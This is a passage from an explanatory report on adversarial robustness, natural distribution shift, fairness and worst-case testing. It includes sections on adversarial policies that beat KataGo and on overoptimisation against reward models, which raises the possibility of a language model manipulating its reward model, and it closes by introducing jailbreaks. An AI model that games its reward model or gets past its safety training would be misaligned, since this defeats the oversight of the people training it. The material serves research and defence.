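FARE with the smaller budget has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, so comparing them largely controls for ordinary accuracy. FARE loses about two points on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, but 15.5 on ObjectNet and 30.2 on ImageNet-A. TeCoA with the smaller budget gains 4.6 points on ImageNet but loses 21.3 on ObjectNet. Adversarial training came with a large loss of natural robustness in these models, whereas Taori and colleagues had mostly found little change.

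The attacks may not be responsible for all of that loss. Further training on ImageNet could make CLIP more dependent on that dataset's peculiarities even without attacks, and Miller and colleagues cite work in which ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy but lowered effective robustness. The table has no version of CLIP with the same additional training on unaltered images. It does show that doubling FARE's budget alone lowers accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet, 9.5 on ObjectNet and 16.9 on ImageNet-A, which suggests that the attacks contribute to the loss.

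ΔCLIP avoids much of this damage. It is the most robust to attack of the models in the table, and it beats CLIP by 3.5 points on ImageNet-R. It still trails CLIP by 5.6 points on ObjectNet and 24.7 on ImageNet-A. But ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different images and captions, so it is unclear whether adversarial training caused these gains and losses. OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, scores nearly the same as ΔCLIP on ImageNet-A.

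Under attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy falls from 60.0% on ImageNet to 49.4% on ImageNetV2, 42.9% on ObjectNet and 21.6% on ImageNet-A. Training at this scale gives much higher robust accuracy on shifted images than FARE and TeCoA achieve, but most of these shifts still reduce it substantially.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of 22 vision-language models, also found that adversarial fine-tuning can hurt performance. The six FARE and TeCoA models averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached. Standard CLIP did better on both. Adding a misleading label is itself an attack that requires only a pen, but it changes a small region of the image far too much to fit inside the norm ball. SigLIP2, a newer family of models trained on images and text, had the best results in nearly every classification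 test. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain its lead.

Ordinary fine-tuning, without any defence, is a further test of whether the two kinds of robustness move together. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained image network with seven methods on six datasets, producing 231 models. As described earlier, robust accuracy on Caltech-256 peaked early in training and then declined. For natural shift they used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They trained on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose early in training and then levelled off, closely following ordinary accuracy, as expected from the linear trend.

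The method also affected accuracy on unseen styles and robustness to attacks differently. Updating every weight gave the highest average accuracy on unseen styles (73%), and updating only the final layer gave the lowest (61%). Both methods gave a poor balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. On a measure of that balance for a set of 200 bird species, updating every weight scored 19% below the average of the seven methods, and updating only the final layer scored 28% below it.

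Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness have different mechanisms. Their curves are consistent with this but don't identify the mechanisms, and the researchers measured each kind on a different dataset. A developer who tracked only accuracy on unseen styles would not notice that robust accuracy had fallen by more than half.

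## Does training against attacks correct for bias in the training data?

A network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on can still withstand small perturbations, because an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4/255 can't turn grass into sand. Training against that attacker doesn't directly penalise reliance on the background, and in some cases it rewards greater reliance.

### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

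*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to measure this kind of bias. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (an ocean or lake) or land (one of two kinds of forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

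A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is still high because the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of those images.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for the worst group directly:

min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[ ℓ(h_θ(x), y) ],

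where P_g is the distribution of images in group g. Unlike adversarial training, group DRO leaves the images alone and looks for the group with the highest average loss. In practice, the developer gives every group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss after each batch, and updates the network on the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the training time, far less than adversarial training with PGD does.

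Group DRO can fail if the network is large enough to memorise the training set. Once the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is also close to zero in the worst group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is rare among men, ordinary training and group DRO both gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy after they tuned each method, with average accuracy in brackets. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are more common in pairs labelled as contradictions.

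| Dataset | Ordinary training | Sampling each group equally often | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, most of the improvement came from showing the network each group equally often. On MultiNLI, this equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, and only group DRO helped.

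Both methods require the developer to know which spurious feature to expect and to label the training images by group. Imperfect labels can still help. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training under a similar penalty on large weights. Adversarial training needs no group labels, so it would be convenient if it also corrected this kind of bias.

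### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exist because networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Adversarial training should teach a network to ignore such patterns, which is one reason to hope that it corrects for bias in the training data.

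They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E_P[ y f(x) ] > 0,

and robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack:

E_P[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label on average. The weak features in the earlier example of the accuracy trade-off are non-robust. Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set.

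To test whether real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They chose a new class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

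| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row reports the harder test. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that learned to label dog shapes "cat" would get real dogs wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in normal images.

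In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build images that contained mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost none. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

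Other adversarial examples may have a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention perturbations that Nakkiran designed to avoid non-robust features, and a network can't learn to classify normal images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that a network should also be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

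### Fragile and spurious are different properties

Researchers who study distribution shift already accept a more general version of this explanation. They think models fail on new data because they rely on superficial patterns that predicted the label in the training data, and that adversarial examples are the special case in which someone deliberately breaks those patterns with a small change. Networks can use patterns that people overlook. When researchers kept only the finest detail in ImageNet pictures, the pictures looked plain grey to people, but networks trained on them still reached 50% accuracy.

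The general account is persuasive, and it fits the earlier result that adversarial risk equals the highest average loss within a small Wasserstein ball. But correcting the special case doesn't necessarily correct the rest. A network that stops relying on one superficial pattern can start relying on another that the attacker can't alter. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks more accurate on noisy images but much less accurate on foggy ones.

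Whether a small change can reverse a feature doesn't determine whether the feature will still predict the label in new data. The examples below are only illustrations.

| | A small perturbation can reverse it | A small perturbation can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Still predicts the label in new data | Fine texture of an animal's fur | Shape of the animal |
| Stops predicting the label in new data | Faint noise from one hospital's scanner | Water behind a bird |

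Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that small perturbations can change, such as fur texture. Group DRO on Waterbirds discourages it from using the background, which is spuriously correlated with the label but hard to change with a small perturbation. Adversarial training may even make a network depend more on the background, because the network can no longer use fur texture.

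### Why an attacker can make a spurious feature worth using

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, work this out for linear regression, where the model predicts a number y as θ·x and the loss is the squared error. Let r = y − θ·x be the error on an unaltered input. An attacker who adds δ changes the error to r − θ·δ. With a budget of ε in the ℓp norm, the largest possible size of θ·δ is ε‖θ‖q, where ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights (1/p + 1/q = 1). The attacker can choose the sign of θ·δ to increase the error, so

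max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of (y − θ·(x + δ))² = ( |r| + ε‖θ‖q )².

If r follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of |r| is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ. Multiplying out the square then gives

adversarial loss ≈ σ² + 1.6σε‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q².

The term σ² is the ordinary loss. The other two terms are a penalty that grows with ‖θ‖q, so reducing ‖θ‖q can lower the adversarial loss even if σ rises slightly.

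Suppose a core feature x₁ determines y, apart from a little noise, and a spurious feature x₂ is a slightly noisy copy of x₁. A model that uses only the core feature has weights (1, 0), and one that uses both equally has weights (0.5, 0.5). The two models make almost the same predictions, but their penalty factors ‖θ‖q differ.

- Against an ℓ2 attacker, the factor is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which falls from 1 to 0.71.
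- Against an ℓ1 attacker, it is the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5.
- Against an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of the weights, which stays at 1.

This happens because the attackers can divide the budget in different ways. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker puts the whole budget into x₁ when the model's weights are (1, 0). If the model uses both features, an ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between them, and an ℓ1 attacker can change only one of them by the full amount. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full ε, so spreading the weights gives no protection.

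For example, suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, both sources of noise have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The last column gives the loss without an attack when x₂ is no longer related to x₁.

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Under ℓ1 attack | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack | Ordinary loss after the correlation breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
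| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Adversarial training with the ℓ2 norm would select the second model, since its loss under attack is 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the first. The second model is more robust to attacks but depends on the spurious feature, so if the correlation breaks, its ordinary loss is about 50 times that of the first.

With the ℓ∞ norm, the result depends on the scale of the features. If x₂ is three times as large as x₁, a weight of 0.33 on x₂ alone makes nearly the same predictions as a weight of 1 on x₁. Moving the weight from x₁ to x₂ lowers the ℓ∞ penalty factor from 1 to 0.33 and the loss under attack from 0.34 to about 0.09. An attack budget that is large relative to the core feature x₁ is then small relative to the spurious feature x₂. This resembles a photograph of a bird with faint markings in front of a large, bright lake.

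In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues measured the share of squared weight on the spurious ones. This share rose with the attack budget for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but for the ℓ∞ norm it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. Against a strong ℓ1 attacker, the model weighted all features equally. With four core features out of ten, that would put 60% of the squared weight on spurious ones.

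The analysis treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which is reasonable for a bird and its background but not, for example, for an object and its colour. It also assumes unlimited data.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They used five benchmarks to compare ordinarily trained networks with 20 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. These 20 were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

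The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and replaces their backgrounds. One version takes each new background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a picture chosen at random. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger drop than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, and by 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

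On Waterbirds, they kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than the ordinary network between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one. On both benchmarks, the gap mostly grew with the budget.

Scores of five and six out of ten are about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. The ℓ2 result is much stronger and agrees with the theory. A loss of ordinary accuracy can't easily explain the difference between the norms, because the two sets of networks lost similar amounts. For example, the ResNet-50s with the largest budgets had 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞) accuracy on ImageNet, down from 75.8%.

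Two other benchmarks measure how much accuracy falls when noise covers the object and when it covers the background. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are weaker clues when there are 1,000 classes, so the scale condition for ℓ∞ training doesn't hold there. This is a conjecture, because they didn't measure the scale of the features.

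The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, shows household objects in unusual places and positions. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks, while the same ratio for common corruptions, which leave the background correlation intact, stayed about the same. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a ratio doesn't fully control for ordinary accuracy. Two models exactly on the trend line in an earlier example, with ordinary accuracies of 90% and 80%, have ratios of 0.86 and 0.83. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, not only the background.

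Results for other architectures mostly agree. A Wide ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap on ImageNet-9 about 50% larger than that of its ordinary counterpart. But in some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory can't explain.

They also tested the connection in the other direction, by adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that red usually went with five of the classes and green with the other five, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were on test images with the same tint pattern, and accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as without one. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget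 couldn't remove it. A developer who tested only on images with the same tint pattern would conclude that the bias had made the model safer.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the bias

A later paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), gives conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations make a model less dependent on a spurious feature. Its analysis uses two normally distributed features. The core feature always points towards the correct label. The spurious feature does so with probability ζ in the training data and 50% in the test data. Each feature has a separability, which is higher when its values for the two labels are further apart relative to their spread.

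Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and then train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. If the second classifier is more accurate than the first on the balanced test data, the perturbations have reduced the second classifier's dependence on the spurious feature.

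They find that training with ℓ∞ perturbations improves accuracy on balanced data for a broad range of separabilities when the bias is moderate. When the bias is severe, it helps only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature is easier to separate, training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations under severe bias can reduce accuracy on balanced data.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both features have a spread of 1, with the core feature centred on ±μ₁ and the spurious feature on ±μ₂. The core feature's average agreement with the label is μ₁. The spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because it points the wrong way in a fraction 1 − ζ of cases. An ℓ∞ attacker subtracts the same ε from both averages, which takes a larger share of the smaller one.

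| Bias ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Average agreement, core | Average agreement, spurious | Share lost at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Core 1%, spurious 5% |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Core 0.5%, spurious 1.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Core 1%, spurious 0.6% |

In the first two rows, the spurious feature loses more of its value, so the second classifier benefits from relying on it less. In the last row, the core feature loses more, which matches Moayeri's finding that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on a spurious feature when its scale is larger. An ℓ2 attacker divides the change in proportion to the classifier's weights, so a spurious feature with a small weight hardly changes, and the benefit in the first two rows doesn't arise.

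The conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is narrow. Wang and colleagues tested linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data, with a budget of 0.01, tiny compared with a spread of 1. They found a similar pattern when they renewed the attack at every training step instead of using the two-stage method, but they have no full theory for that case. They point out that nobody has a good way to measure separability in real images. Developers therefore can't yet use these conditions to predict whether ℓ∞ training on a collection of photographs will reduce bias or increase it.

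### Wider gaps between classes

Adversarial training can also make performance uneven when the training data are balanced. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. They trained it both normally and with PGD at 8/255, then compared the error rates by class.

| Class | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, PGD training | Error under attack, PGD training |
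|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Without adversarial training, the error rate under attack was 100% for all four classes. Adversarial training lowered it for every class, but by 66 points for cars and only 17 for cats. Cats also lost the most ordinary accuracy, and the gap in ordinary error between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another architecture, another dataset, ℓ2 training and randomised smoothing.

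The size of the effect depends on whether one measures the difference between error rates or their ratio. Cats had about six times the error rate of cars both before and after adversarial training. A method that raised every error rate by the same factor would widen the gap in percentage points without favouring any class. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with an example in which adversarial training lowers accuracy on one class and raises it on another.

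In their example, two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, and the harder class has a larger spread. The linear classifier with the lowest adversarial error rate is the one that would be best if both means were closer to zero, so its boundary moves into the harder class. Suppose the means along the direction the classifier uses are +2 for the harder class and −2 for the easier one, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best ordinary classifier puts its boundary at −0.34 and misclassifies 12.1% of the harder class and 4.9% of the easier one. If an attacker can move each input by 1 along this direction, the most robust classifier puts its boundary at +0.24. On unaltered inputs, it misclassifies 18.9% of the harder class and 1.3% of the easier one.

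The average error rate rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, so lower overall accuracy doesn't account for the wider gap. But in the CIFAR-10 table, ordinary error rose for all four classes, including the easy ones. The real networks probably become less accurate overall and also shift in favour of easier classes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also finds larger differences between classes after adversarial training, in a wide range of set-ups. It attributes the differences partly to classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, and reports that the distinction between robust and non-robust features explains little of the gap between classes.

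More recent networks still have the problem. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Cats had the lowest score in 76% of the networks, and networks with a higher overall score tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. This may be partly arithmetic, since a network that scores near zero on every class can't have a large gap. Shah and colleagues suggest that the weakness on cats comes from the data rather than the training method. This fits Xu's results, where cats had the highest error rate of the four classes even with ordinary training.

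Developers can reduce these gaps by applying the worst-group idea to classes within adversarial training:

min over θ of max over classes c of E_{P_c}[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Several methods aim at something like this. Xu and colleagues give more weight to a class when its error exceeds the average by more than a set amount. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) criticises that method for lowering accuracy on the classes that were doing well. Its own method adjusts the strength of the attack for each class, and it reports worst-class accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points higher than other methods. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also tests reweighting the classes and reports that overall accuracy or robustness fell.

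### Gaps between groups of people

Adversarial training can keep an attack from widening a gap between groups of people without closing the existing gap. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this on Adult Income, a set of 45,222 records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models. An attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

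The demographic-parity gap is the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the same share for women. The table gives it in percentage points for logistic regression, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Gap without an attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 |
| PGD | 18.48 | 19.18 |
| PGD with a limit on the gap | 9.13 | 9.17 |

PGD training removed about 86% of the increase in the gap caused by the attack but left the original gap almost unchanged. Results were similar for a small neural network. To halve the gap, Rivas and Frank had to add an explicit limit on it to the training objective. This lowered the logistic model's accuracy under attack, averaged over the two income classes, from 71.9% to 67.3%.

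Reducing one gap can also reverse another. Among actual high earners, the PGD-trained logistic model's recognition rate under attack was 16.1 points higher for men than for women. With the limit in place, it was 2.7 points higher for women. For the neural network, a 9.9-point gap in favour of men became a 9.8-point gap in favour of women. These estimates vary by about five points between runs, so the direction of the 2.7-point gap is uncertain.

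Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness on the same dataset. Their own PGD-trained logistic model was less fair on one measure too. The difference in recognising high earners without an attack rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although with only three runs this could be chance.

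## When does a deployed system need a worst-case test, and when an average?

Rivas and Frank measured the gap between men and women in their income model, both with and without an attack. For a company using such a model, the gap without an attack is the relevant one if people report their age and working hours truthfully. If some of them adjust the figures to get a better answer, the gap under attack matters as well.

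### Nature, attackers and optimisers

In many deployments, inputs come from weather, cameras and customers, and nobody chooses them with the model's errors in mind. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause errors. An optimiser can also find such inputs, though unintentionally, because it searches for whatever the model scores highly. For example, a program might write a thousand answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest.

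Suppose a model fails on one in a million inputs from its ordinary distribution. In 100 million ordinary queries, the expected number of failures is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100. If the failures are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. When each failure costs the company a refund, the average is all it needs to know. When a single failure could kill someone, the company needs the chance of at least one failure in N queries, which is

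1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the failure rate. For 100 million queries this is practically 100%, and for 10,000 queries it is 1%.

The same formula applies to someone who wants a failure and keeps drawing inputs at random.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

An attacker who can search for errors does far better than one who tries random changes. For the linear CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, no realistic number of random changes would cause an error, but a single gradient step did. A failure rate therefore predicts an attacker's success only if the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the test.

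If a developer runs N test queries and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Confirming even a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million queries without a failure.

| Who selects the inputs | What the developer wants to know | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with errors in mind | Total harm from many small failures | Average failure rate on realistic data |
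| Nobody with errors in mind | Whether any severe failure will happen | Chance of at least one failure in the expected number of queries |
| An attacker limited to N random tries | Whether any try will work | Chance of at least one failure in N tries |
| An attacker who can search | Whether any allowed input fails | Maximum loss within the threat model |
| An optimiser | How good the selected outputs are | True quality of those outputs at the planned amount of optimisation |

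Probabilistic robustness, which allows a model to fail on a stated share of perturbations, belongs in the third row. If that share is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 random perturbations may still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers can't always tell which row applies to their system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that when a model behaves oddly, the defender may not know whether the cause is new but genuine input or an attack. A rise in the error count looks the same in both cases.

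### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to a weak player

Because accurate image classifiers can still fail under attack, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance.

The board game Go shows the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness more clearly than images do. The best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules determine who has won, so the result can't be disputed.

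Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

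The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training on 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The attackers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making these passes, and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the original KataGo with ten million visits.

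KataGo beats professionals but loses to both adversaries, which lose to human amateurs. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents can't reveal KataGo's weakness against the adversaries.

KataGo trained against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spot and little chance of discovering it. Self-play resembles adversarial training in that each player tries to exploit the other, but the proof that it converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit applies to an idealised version.

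*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's official training. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the ring attack. The second defence alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability.

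All three still lost to newly trained adversaries. The table gives results for the first two. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
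| KataGo, May 2024 | Variant with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were trained on. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series when it had enough search, and with a lot of search it was harder to attack than the undefended KataGo. But the separate adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring attack, and people find these variants no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalise poorly, and suspect that self-play is at fault, since changing the architecture didn't help.

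Treating each attempt as independent understates the risk when an attacker can reuse a weakness. Finding the ring attack on KataGo took a great deal of computation, but human experts then learned it from the recorded games and could use it consistently, beating several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. KataGo's average strength is still the right measure for someone who uses it to review their own games, but a tournament organiser who offered a prize for beating it would need a worst-case test.

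### Searching for a high score instead of an error

Developers of language models often train a reward model on pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people preferred. The reward model can then score any response, and the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

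Selecting responses with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a response picked at random, the average error is zero. The highest score among 1,000 responses is about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error, so the reward model overrates the selected response by about 2.3. An attacker who picked the response with the largest error would get an error of about 3.2. The error in the optimiser's selection is about 70% of that worst case, although the selected response is still much better than a typical one.

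In this example, more selection always helps a little. Real reward models behave worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as they optimised harder. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

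gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses it drops to 1.16, so the extra computation makes the selected response worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it still fit the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights instead of selecting among its responses, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a different formula.

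Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, which independent, normally distributed errors can't explain, mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may still reward length when it no longer helps. The optimiser creates its own distribution shift, and that shift depends on the reward model, just as an attacker's changes depend on the model under attack. KL corresponds to the budget ε. They distinguish this from a language model actively manipulating its reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

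Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same average loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well when optimised against. An average test can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but it doesn't show how hard the developer can safely optimise against the chosen model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how that limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL of at most K, the gain in average quality over the original language model satisfies

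gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and a large K, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ. A thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 6.4σ. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The independence assumption is strong because it means a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas reward models are useful only if they generalise. The bound also limits the gain but does not explain why quality would fall beyond the peak. The experiments do support slow growth, however. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared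 with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to separate for this proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger ones. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of selecting and reweighting its responses.

A developer who plans to use a reward model to pick the best of 1,000 responses should have people check responses picked that way. The model's accuracy on random pairs doesn't show how accurate it will be on the responses it ranks highest.

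### Why a refusal rate says little about attacks on language models

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets past this training. It resembles an adversarial example, but adversarial examples are usually defined using a norm ball and a fixed label, and a language model has neither.

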